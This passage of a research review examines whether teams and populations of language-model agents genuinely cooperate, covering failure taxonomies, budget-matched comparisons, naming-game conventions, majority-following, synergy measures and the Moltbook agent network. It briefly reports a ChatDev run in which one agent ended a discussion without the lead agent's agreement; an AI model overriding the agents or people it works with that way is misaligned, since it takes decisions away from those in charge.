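La Malfa and colleagues support their argument with surveys of how researchers build and test teams. They classified the environments in 112 benchmark papers published from 2023 to April 2025. Most environments were deterministic, moved in discrete steps and showed each agent only part of the situation, and the great majority represented everything as text. Such environments suit language models but would be hard for a robot or a conventional program to join.

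They also looked for asynchronous interaction, in which agents act without waiting for a turn, and found 22 works that modelled or discussed it. To indicate the size of the field, they point to an online list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents. They searched a different set of papers, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a proportion. The 22 works include some on debates that run in rounds, so a stricter count would be lower and would strengthen their case.

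Asynchrony matters because much of social ability consists of choosing when to act. In the software team in the table above, the tester has to wait until the programmer finishes. If it could interrupt, it might stop the programmer from building on a mistake.

Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour (roughly, group behaviour that no member shows alone), only a few defined a clear way to measure it. Most described the most striking examples.

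These surveys are good evidence that, up to spring 2025, researchers usually scripted how agents interacted. They don't show what the models would do with more freedom, because researchers can't observe whether an agent would speak out of turn if the system never lets it.

### The 37% of failures

As evidence about the models themselves, La Malfa and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment between agents causes 37% of team failures. The figure comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), for which experts read records of popular team frameworks running on models such as GPT-4o and sorted the failures into 14 types. The April 2025 version puts 36.94% of failures in a group called inter-agent misalignment.

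However, the shares of the three groups add up to 100%, so 37% is a share of all recorded errors, not of failed runs, which can each contain several errors. The largest error type in the group, at almost 14 percentage points, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can also occur when an agent works alone. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for another 11.65 points. Withholding information and ignoring a teammate's input together account for less than two.

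In the final version, which covers 1,642 records, the same group comes to about 32%, with 13.2 points for mismatches between reasoning and action and about 19 for everything else. The 37% figure is out of date, and it was always too broad to measure a lack of social ability.

The team's design may cause some of the remaining errors. Cemri and colleagues compare the teams with human organizations, where capable people fail because of bad structure. In some ChatDev runs, the chief product officer agent ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Changes to roles and structure improved ChatDev's results by up to 15.6%, but Cemri and colleagues still considered such fixes insufficient. *ToMAS* (2026) similarly concludes that clear role descriptions reduce design errors, but that agents still lose track of what their teammates know and intend.

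Later studies have not produced a better percentage. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies failures among agents with private information but makes no claim about how often each occurs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several causes and examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer. To show that withholding information causes failures, researchers would also have to count how often agents withhold it in successful runs.

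### Whether a script rules out cooperation

La Malfa and colleagues raise the most practical objection to their own argument, which is that an orchestrator and a good workflow may be all that a complex team needs. Several large companies build their tools on that assumption, and a developer who wants working software has little reason to care whether cooperation is native. But the objection treats the agents as components, so it justifies the product without refuting the argument.

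Human teams are a more serious problem for the argument that agents with scripted roles aren't cooperating. A surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse follow assigned roles and a written protocol, and nobody doubts that they are cooperating. An assigned role therefore doesn't rule out cooperation. How the agent acts when its role stops fitting the situation matters more. For example, a nurse who sees that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee will speak up, even if it isn't the nurse's turn to speak.

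An experimenter could test whether agents on a software team share information without being told to. The tester agent's prompt would contain a fact that only the programmer agent needs, such as a change in the customer's plans, with no instruction to pass it on. The harness would have to let the tester send a message at any time. Otherwise, the tester might stay silent only because the orchestrator gave it no chance to speak.

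Wooldridge's later remarks also allow for designed structure. In the abstract of a May 2026 keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), he recalls that the field's original image was a team of experts solving a problem beyond any one of them. He describes DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for scientific research, as structured in exactly that way. But such a team requires distinct expertise, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) points out that in some frameworks every member is the same model with the same capabilities. Calling one copy a tester doesn't by itself give it any expertise that the copy called a programmer lacks.

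Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, respond to the claim that models learn alone. Unlike a typical reinforcement-learning agent, a language model has learned much social behaviour from human text before it interacts with a partner. They therefore want to study how this prior knowledge combines with the social situation, much as psychologists study personality and circumstances together. They treat social pre-training as one design choice among several, and call their questions complementary to those of La Malfa and colleagues.

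Human text is full of people bargaining, apologizing and asking what someone meant, which weakens the inference from "trained singly" to "not social". But a model that learns to predict the next line of a recorded argument has no effect on the argument, because the other person's reply is already in the record. It can learn what people tend to do in a conversation without learning how a partner would have responded to its own words.

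Bădică and colleagues, who come from the older field, take a middle position. They think command of natural language gives models a powerful means of social ability, but that many current teams of models are better described as distributed applications than as classic multi-agent systems.

### Training models together

Reinforcement learning can supply the missing consequences. Several agents talk or play, and the result of the episode becomes a reward. In the simplest method, training changes agent A's weights $\theta_A$ in the direction

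$$\Delta\theta_A \propto R_A \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_A} \log \pi_A(m_t \mid h_t)$$

where $R_A$ is A's reward, $m_t$ is A's message at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the conversation so far, including the partner's messages. Suppose A asks the partner a question, the answer contains a useful fact and the pair succeeds. Training then makes A more likely to ask such questions, which it could not have learned by watching the partner talk to someone else.

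Developers have begun to train language models this way. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Liu and colleagues had models play multi-turn games against themselves and found that the models' reasoning improved. *One Model, All Roles* also uses self-play, with SOTOPIA conversations in place of games. La Malfa and colleagues themselves cite several methods that fine-tune models together, so their claim that models are trained singly describes usual practice and does not hold for models that have learned with partners.

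Joint training doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. Liu and colleagues used zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the models had a reason to respond to an opponent but not to help one. With a shared reward, if a good programmer succeeds while the tester writes only praise, the praise gets reinforced too. Self-play in Hanabi showed that partners that learn together can develop habits that work with nobody else. Evidence of better cooperation would have to come from tests with partners the models didn't train with, not from better reasoning after training.

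Developers have also trained models to run teams. Ke and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator to choose a team's whole configuration. Their own comparisons showed an advantage of 8.9 percentage points, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that a later audit found the same method 2.4 points behind its baselines. Even if such an orchestrator succeeded, the third step of the argument would largely hold, because the other agents would still interact only when the orchestrator arranged it, even though a model rather than a person would write the workflow.

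### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

La Malfa and colleagues suspect that many teams only combine separate answers. Comparing a team with a single model on an equal budget tests this, because a team makes many model calls, and extra calls help even without communication. In results by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote of the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate did better than a single answer but worse than the vote.

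Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine published studies. A team beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and vote. Six of the nine studies were designed to check claims about teams sceptically, so these numbers don't measure how often teams help in general.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. The averages across four models and two sets of questions were:

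| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer on the way from one agent to the next, but they can't add any. The theorem guarantees that the single agent can do at least as well only if it makes full use of what it sees. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent.

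Orchestrators can also be worth using. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams of independent agents but 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before passing work on. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found both differences in teams pursuing business goals.

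The comparisons on shared questions support the suspicion that many teams gain little from talking. They don't show whether language models can cooperate, because every agent can already read all the information the others have. The theorem doesn't apply in the same way when each agent holds information that the others can't see, as in the task with four candidates. Such tasks test cooperation more fairly, since a team can't solve them reliably without communicating.

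### Finding out what teammates can do

An agent that chose its own partners would depend less on an orchestrator, but it would have to find out who is good at what. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 50 arithmetic questions to pass one at a time to either of two teammates. One teammate answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent saw each teammate's record so far but not these rates.

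In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one teammate within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often choosing the weaker one. Some wrong choices are unavoidable with so little evidence. Even after each teammate had answered 25 questions, the better one would be ahead only about 72% of the time. Spending a whole run with the weaker teammate also loses only about five correct answers. Still, the result shows that the agents stopped comparing teammates long before they could know which was better.

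A standard algorithm avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It chooses the teammate with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is teammate $i$'s success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of questions it has received, $t$ is the round and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. A teammate with few questions gets a large bonus, so the algorithm returns to it from time to time.

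Choi and colleagues built a more elaborate version for teams whose members differ in ability or information, and it improved the teams' results. Prompting the agents to balance trying new teammates against relying on proven ones often worked worse than choosing teammates at random. This supports the claim that good coordination comes from the design, at least for these models, which are now well behind the best. The two-teammate test may not measure anything social, because each teammate was just a fixed success rate. An agent might make the same mistake with two slot machines, and describing the teammates as slot machines would be a simple asocial control.

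Agents can nevertheless divide work without assigned roles. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), two agents in a simulated physical environment took on different roles even though they ran the same planning program and could share what they saw but not what they intended. Yet even with complete information about their surroundings, the agents that used Llama models mispredicted the type of their partner's next action more than half the time. The agents may have divided the work by reacting to each other's positions and past actions, which requires neither a script nor much understanding of the partner.

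## Conventions and emergence in groups of language models

Agents that interact without assigned roles can develop a shared habit that nobody planned. Some of these habits are conventions, which each member of a group follows because the others do, even though another choice would have worked as well. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did it.

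Researchers often call such habits emergent, but few measure emergence. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, define emergence strictly. A convention emerges when agents that only try to coordinate with whoever they meet arrive at a choice the whole group shares, without any central institution.

Agreement alone doesn't meet this definition. If 24 agents all choose the letter A, they may have influenced each other, or each may have preferred A from the start. In one experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues let agents choose any letter of the alphabet. The groups always settled on A, but agents that had not yet interacted with any others also overwhelmingly chose A. To show that a group did something its members would not have done alone, an experimenter has to know what the members choose before they interact.

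### One round of the naming game

The main experiment is a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how shared words arise. It has 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten letters that serve as possible names. One round goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. It gives each agent the rules, the ten letters in random order, and a record of that agent's last five rounds, including both players' choices and the points.
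3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the round to both agents' records and picks a new pair.

The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention a larger group or that the partner keeps changing. Each agent therefore has a reason to match its partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

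At first, most pairs fail to match, and several letters are about equally popular. Then one letter becomes dominant. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on a letter within about 15 population rounds (an agent plays once or twice per round on average). Groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

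### How a group becomes biased

If the letters are equally good, each should win equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won much more often than others, even when agents showed no preference at the start. The effect is clearest with only two letters, Q and M:

| Model | Agents with no memory that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
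| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The result for Claude is weak evidence of bias, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The other three results are strong evidence of bias.

The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by examining what an agent chooses after each possible history. After one round, it nearly always repeats a letter that matched and nearly always switches after a mismatch, whether the letter was Q or M. After two mismatches, it no longer treats the two letters alike. An agent that played M and then Q, and met the opposite letter both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, while an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time. Across the most likely histories, agents chose M in 56.3%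 of third rounds. Each extra M makes M more likely to match, so its lead grows until all the agents use it.

Each agent therefore had the bias, but showed it only after certain histories. The test of individual agents missed it because their memories were empty. Giving a lone agent invented histories would have revealed it. The group's interactions produced the histories that triggered the bias, and turned a slight individual preference into unanimity.

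### Overturning a convention

To test how firmly a group holds a convention, the researchers filled every agent's memory with rounds in which both players had chosen the same letter. They then replaced some agents with committed ones, which always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn Q | Needed to overturn M |
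|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 | 16 |

In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Claude's threshold was close to that, at five of 24 agents (21%). Llama 2 needed 16 of 24 agents to overturn M, which is a majority. The model thresholds are approximate because they come from only ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3.

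The zero for Llama 3.1 means that groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Q was therefore never a convention for these agents, since they didn't keep it even when everyone else used it. Agreement within a group may not be a convention, and disturbing the agreement is a good way to test whether it is.

### Remembered or worked out

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections to the experiment. One concerns the naming game's rule that when two agents match, the program removes the other names from their lists. This makes a later match on the same name more likely, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the model goes on to pick that name.

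This rule could explain why a pair sticks to its name, but different pairs match on different names, and the group still has to settle on one. A later study by largely the same team also suggests the rule isn't necessary. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, let agents keep their last five rounds whether or not they had matched, and nearly all groups still reached agreement.

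The other, more serious objection is data leakage, which means that a model has already seen the test, or its results, in training. Language models were probably trained on research about coordination games, so the agents may recognize the game and reproduce its known result. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge on one choice, but many did predict it.

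Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, also asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Every model answered "one" in all five attempts. A model that identifies only one opponent is unlikely to be reproducing what it has read about populations. GPT-4.1 had also predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice, which would prevent agreement in a population because different pairs would lock in to different names.

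A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose every agent repeats its letter after a match and takes its partner's letter after a mismatch, which is nearly what Llama 3.1 did after one round. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, they swap letters, so the number of agents playing each letter never changes, and a group that starts with 12 of each stays that way. Real agents can leave this split because they sometimes break the pattern and can remember five rounds. But a slightly different remembered strategy would also let the group settle on one letter. If agents kept their own letter after half of their mismatches, the numbers would drift until every agent played the same letter.

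A model might remember how the game ends, or it might remember a good way to play. There is strong evidence that the models were not remembering the ending. Some groups chose between random strings of six characters, so they could not have learned from earlier text which string should win. Committed minorities also overturned agreements that would have held if the models had been remembering an ending.

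None of these tests rules out a remembered strategy. An agent that has learned to match whatever its recent partners played would also adopt a committed minority's convention. Barrie and Törnberg point out that disguising the names doesn't hide the structure of the game. They would find a completely new game or full control over the training data more convincing, but they admit that both are hard to arrange. Examining the model's internal workings may also help. A more modest test would be to ask a model for its strategy in every situation, write simple programs that follow it, and see whether groups of these programs reach agreement as quickly as groups of models do, and with the same biases.

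The dispute has less bearing on whether the agents respond to their partners. People learn strategies too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the expected outcome in coordination games. If all the agents bring the same remembered strategy and the winning name still depends on who met whom, the convention has emerged in the strict sense. An experimenter could test this by replacing the partner's choices in each agent's record with random letters. If groups of initially unbiased agents still agreed, their agreement would not be coming from one another.

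### From three agents to ten thousand

The 2026 study tested how a group's size affects which name wins. Flint and colleagues used four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Running a language model millions of times would have cost too much, so they took advantage of the agents' short memories. With two words and five remembered rounds, an agent can have only

$$\frac{4^{6}-1}{3} = 1{,}365$$

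different memories, including the empty one. For each memory, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. They then simulated groups by drawing from these stored probabilities, and checked that the simulations closely matched games in which the models chose live.

Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others, and created preferences where there had been none. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The direction of the change also depended on the model. Individual Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama agents started with nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The researchers use "misalignment" to mean this gap between individual and group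 preferences, not a conflict with human values.

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups that reached agreement chose "African" with these frequencies:

| Group size | Share of groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early matches can decide the outcome, so either word can win. In a large group, the effects of chance matches mostly cancel out, and the slight bias in how agents respond to their histories determines which word wins. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another. A test with 24 agents may therefore miss a bias that would decide the outcome in a group of a thousand.

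For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. It is a mean-field equation, which ignores individual encounters and tracks only the share of agents in each state. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The term $-x_k$ stands for agents that lose memory $k$ because they play another round, and the sum stands for agents that gain it. An agent with memory $i$ meets one with memory $j$ at a rate proportional to $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the first agent has memory $k$ afterwards.

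The right-hand side is zero when all agents use the same word, so a group in full agreement can stay there. The agreement is stable if a few agents who stray return to the shared word instead of drawing others away. For most combinations, only agreement on the favoured word was stable, or agreement on either word was. In the second case, the outcome depends on the starting point. For "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable for Llama, and large Llama groups did keep using both words.

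These results also limit what "emergent" can mean here. The outcome could not have been predicted from the agents' first choices, but it can be calculated without running the group if we know how a single agent responds to all 1,365 memories. The calculation assumes that all agents use the same model and that any two can meet. When agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, which is closer to a real conversation, bias again grew with group size, but the researchers could test only smaller groups this way.

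### A thousand agents that see everyone

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), later published in *Science Advances*, studies much larger groups of live models. In August 2026, Öz reported on the study in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions. The program repeatedly picks one agent, shows it a list of the other agents' current opinions and asks it to choose again. The agents have no memory and get no reward for agreeing.

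Let $m$ be the lead of opinion A, meaning the share of agents that hold A minus the share that hold B. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses A was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The number $\beta$, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet tend to point the same way.

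Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold A, so that $m = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, the next agent chooses A about 60% of the time, which is the share that already holds it, so the lead doesn't tend to grow. With $\beta = 3.75$, the next agent chooses A about 82% of the time, and the lead grows quickly. Agreement therefore requires $\beta$ above 1.

Complete agreement is harder in a larger group. When everyone else holds A, an agent still strays to B with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. In a group of $N$ agents, about one will be straying at any time if

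$$N e^{-2\beta} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta = \frac{\ln N}{2}$$

For 1,000 agents, this is about 3.5. A group with a smaller $\beta$ can have a large majority but will hardly ever be unanimous. For most models, $\beta$ fell as the list of opinions grew longer, so larger groups tended to have a lower $\beta$ even though they needed a higher one to become unanimous.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that can readily agree has about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. More capable models generally followed the majority more closely. They measured how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree in only one run, so that part of the result is less secure than the formula.

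De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 150 to 300 people in an informal human group. The comparison is weak because the human number is how many relationships people can maintain, while the agents only read a list. Öz quotes De Marzo as saying the study shows "a basic ingredient" and not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

The agreement also doesn't meet the strict definition of emergence, because the program gives every agent a report on the whole group. Flint Ashery and colleagues exclude such set-ups in their reply, although they accept that many researchers use the word more loosely. The reports probably also explain why group size has opposite effects in the two experiments, since De Marzo's agents have to read a longer list as the group grows and agents that meet in pairs don't.

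An agent in this experiment responds to what the others chose, since the list of their choices is its only information. It might respond in the same way to a list of coloured balls. De Marzo and colleagues found that the models could count long lists about equally well, so the differences between the models don't come from counting. Presenting the same list as the contents of a jar would show whether it matters to an agent that the opinions belong to other agents.

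### Information that only a group carries

Agents can also coordinate by doing different things, such as when one cook chops while another stirs. Agreement is a poor measure of this kind of coordination, so some researchers measure information instead.

Suppose two agents each toss a coin and write down 0 or 1. The outcome is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Someone who sees only the first agent's bit knows nothing about the outcome, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or not. The same is true of someone who sees only the second agent's bit. Someone who sees both knows the outcome exactly. In symbols, with $I$ for the information that one thing carries about another,

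$$I(X_1;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1,X_2;Y) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Information that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone is called synergy. It contrasts with redundant information, which each agent carries, and unique information, which only one does:

| Outcome | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two independent bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |
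| A bit that both agents hold | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Agent 1's bit; agent 2's is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |

Real cases mix these kinds, and partial information decomposition is a method for separating them. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes the method as a common standard. Under this standard, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

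By this standard, the final agreement in the naming game would not count as emergent. The winning name varies across many runs, but any single agent's final choice reveals it. The information is therefore completely redundant, which is almost the opposite of the pattern this standard picks out. Readers learn little from a report of "emergence" unless it also defines the term.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

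In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a game that requires agents to differ. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden number. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are.

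Suppose the hidden number is 134 and every agent halves the remaining range in the same way. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses give totals of 130, which is too low, and 140, which is too high. No whole number lies between 13 and 14, so identical agents can never succeed. They could reach 134 if six guessed 13 and four guessed 14, but they cannot discuss who should guess which number.

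Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt, which Riedl calls the theory-of-mind prompt, kept the characters and added instructions to consider what the other agents might guess and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If agents complement each other under this prompt, they may simply be following the second instruction.

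One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group predicts its own next result with how well its members do so separately:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, the sum of its guesses minus the hidden number. $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess was from an equal share of that number. If the group's error contains 1 bit of information about the next error and no agent's guess contains any by itself, as in the XOR example, the score is 1. If all ten agents' guesses contain that same bit, the score is $1 - 10 = -9$. A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because redundancy lowers the score.

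Short games can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the real scores with scores from data shuffled in two ways. The first shuffle exchanges guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the round's total but removes any stable roles, such as one agent always guessing low. The second rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which keeps each guess with the agent that made it but breaks up the sequence in which the agents adjusted. Comparing the two helps show whether a pattern depends on which agent made each guess or on the order of the guesses.

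The evidence from the score $S$ is weak. Only about 3.5% of groups had a score significant at the 5% level, fewer than one would expect if there were no synergy. But a test that pooled all the groups was highly significant, and the typical score was above the shuffled one with every prompt. These results suggest a slight general tendency toward synergy but don't identify it in any particular group.

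A second measure tests whether two agents' current guesses jointly predict their next guesses in a way neither does alone. A third measures how much information three agents together provide about the group's next error.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

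Groups with the theory-of-mind prompt had the least synergy between pairs but were the most predictable from the behaviour of a few members. Riedl found that a third agent's behaviour added almost no information about the group beyond what the best pair provided. These agents mostly carried the same information, so the prompt seems to have made them more aligned, with little sign that it made them more synergistic. They also differed from each other more consistently than agents with the other prompts, as they would if some regularly guessed higher than others.

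The prompts made no significant difference to how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both succeeded more often. Riedl suggests that a group needs both a shared direction and different contributions. This is plausible for a game that identical agents usually can't win, but the theory-of-mind prompt's effect on success through synergy was just short of the usual level of significance.

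Four other models played the same game, with about 100 groups for each prompt:

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Pooled test of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | Not significant |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | Significant |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | Not significant |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | Significant |

The results are more mixed than Riedl's conclusion that synergy is robust across the more capable models. Gemini had the highest success rates, but the pooled test detected no synergy in its groups. Its typical scores were still above the shuffled ones with two of the three prompts. For three of the four models, groups did better when given only characters than when also told to think about others.

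Qwen3 agents had the unusual problem of sometimes reasoning in circles. They knew that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, but couldn't decide how to allow for other players whose guesses might also have changed. Some correctly recognized that possibility, but this didn't help them choose a number. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

### Synergy between agents that never meet

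The XOR example shows that synergy can occur without social behaviour. The two coins could be tossed in different cities by people who don't know about each other's toss. The synergy comes from how the outcome depends on the two bits, not from any response of one agent to another. Riedl also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, since very simple learning systems can produce it.

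The guessing game links the agents only through shared feedback, as a room's temperature links two thermostats. Some agents with the theory-of-mind prompt mentioned the others. One wrote, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10". Choosing a number for this reason would be social action by Weber's standard. But the remark is weak evidence that the agent did so, because the prompt asked for this kind of reasoning and the stated reason may not have determined the guess.

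The measure also depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. Riedl and Rosas say researchers must decide what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and how to define redundancy. No definition of redundancy is best for every purpose, and some of the properties researchers want in a definition are incompatible. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more agents, so a study of ten agents has to rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores.

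In Riedl's own checks, the result depended on these choices. The main analysis sorted guesses into two groups, high and low. With three groups and a correction for steady trends over time, agents given the theory-of-mind prompt showed no sign of synergy between pairs, while agents given the other two prompts did. When Riedl instead corrected for the behaviour of simulated agents that simply halve the range, only agents given the theory-of-mind prompt showed synergy. Riedl considers the second correction stricter because it removes patterns that agents would produce without coordinating. Even so, the conclusion reverses with the choice of correction, so it needs support from a different kind of test.

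One such test would keep the feedback the same and change what the agent believes about its source. The experimenter could tell one agent that nine cautious players are making the other guesses, and another that a machine adds a fixed amount to its number. After the same sequence of "too high" and "too low", an agent that takes other players into account should guess differently in the two cases. If it guesses the same, it is probably only following the feedback, even if its group shows high synergy.

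## Mutual influence on networks of AI agents

In the naming game, the experimenter decides what each agent sees and when the game ends. Researchers don't have that control on public networks of AI agents, but agents there can meet thousands of others over weeks or months. Researchers have used two of these networks, Moltbook and the older Chirper.ai, to study whether agents change one another in lasting ways. Most of the Moltbook studies find little sign of lasting influence, while a study of Chirper.ai reports that it does occur.

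### How an agent takes part in Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles the discussion site Reddit. Accounts write posts in themed communities, comment on other posts and vote. People can read the site, but it reserves posting for AI agents. These typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps a language-model agent available on its owner's computer. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how such an agent takes part:

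1. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent registers, and the owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X.
2. The agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a list of recurring tasks that OpenClaw runs on a timer.
3. When a visit is due, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. It reads the feed and may write a comment or a post.
4. The agent saves the time of the visit and waits for the next one.

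At first, visits were at least four hours apart. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes. An agent can also respond sooner if another account mentions it, and its owner can tell it to post at any time.

Researchers disagree about what Moltbook's agents remember between visits. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, credit them with memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that they have none that persists across sessions. The site's design settles most of the disagreement. Some information must persist, because an agent has to know when it last visited, and its task list and personality description are files that outlast a session. An agent could keep notes on other agents in the same way, and its old posts stay on the site. But until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for looking at replies to the agent's own posts. Agents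 could therefore have a lasting memory of their social life, but the routine did not add to it or put it back into the prompt. How much a particular agent remembered depended on its owner's set-up.

Moltbook grew quickly and then lost most of its active accounts. According to Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, it listed over 2.6 million registered agents on 12 February, but only about 121,000 accounts had written a post by 9 March. By then, 92.7% of the accounts with at least five posts or comments had been silent for more than two days. Daily posts had also roughly halved after Moltbook told agents not to post just because some time had passed.

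### Two tests of socialization

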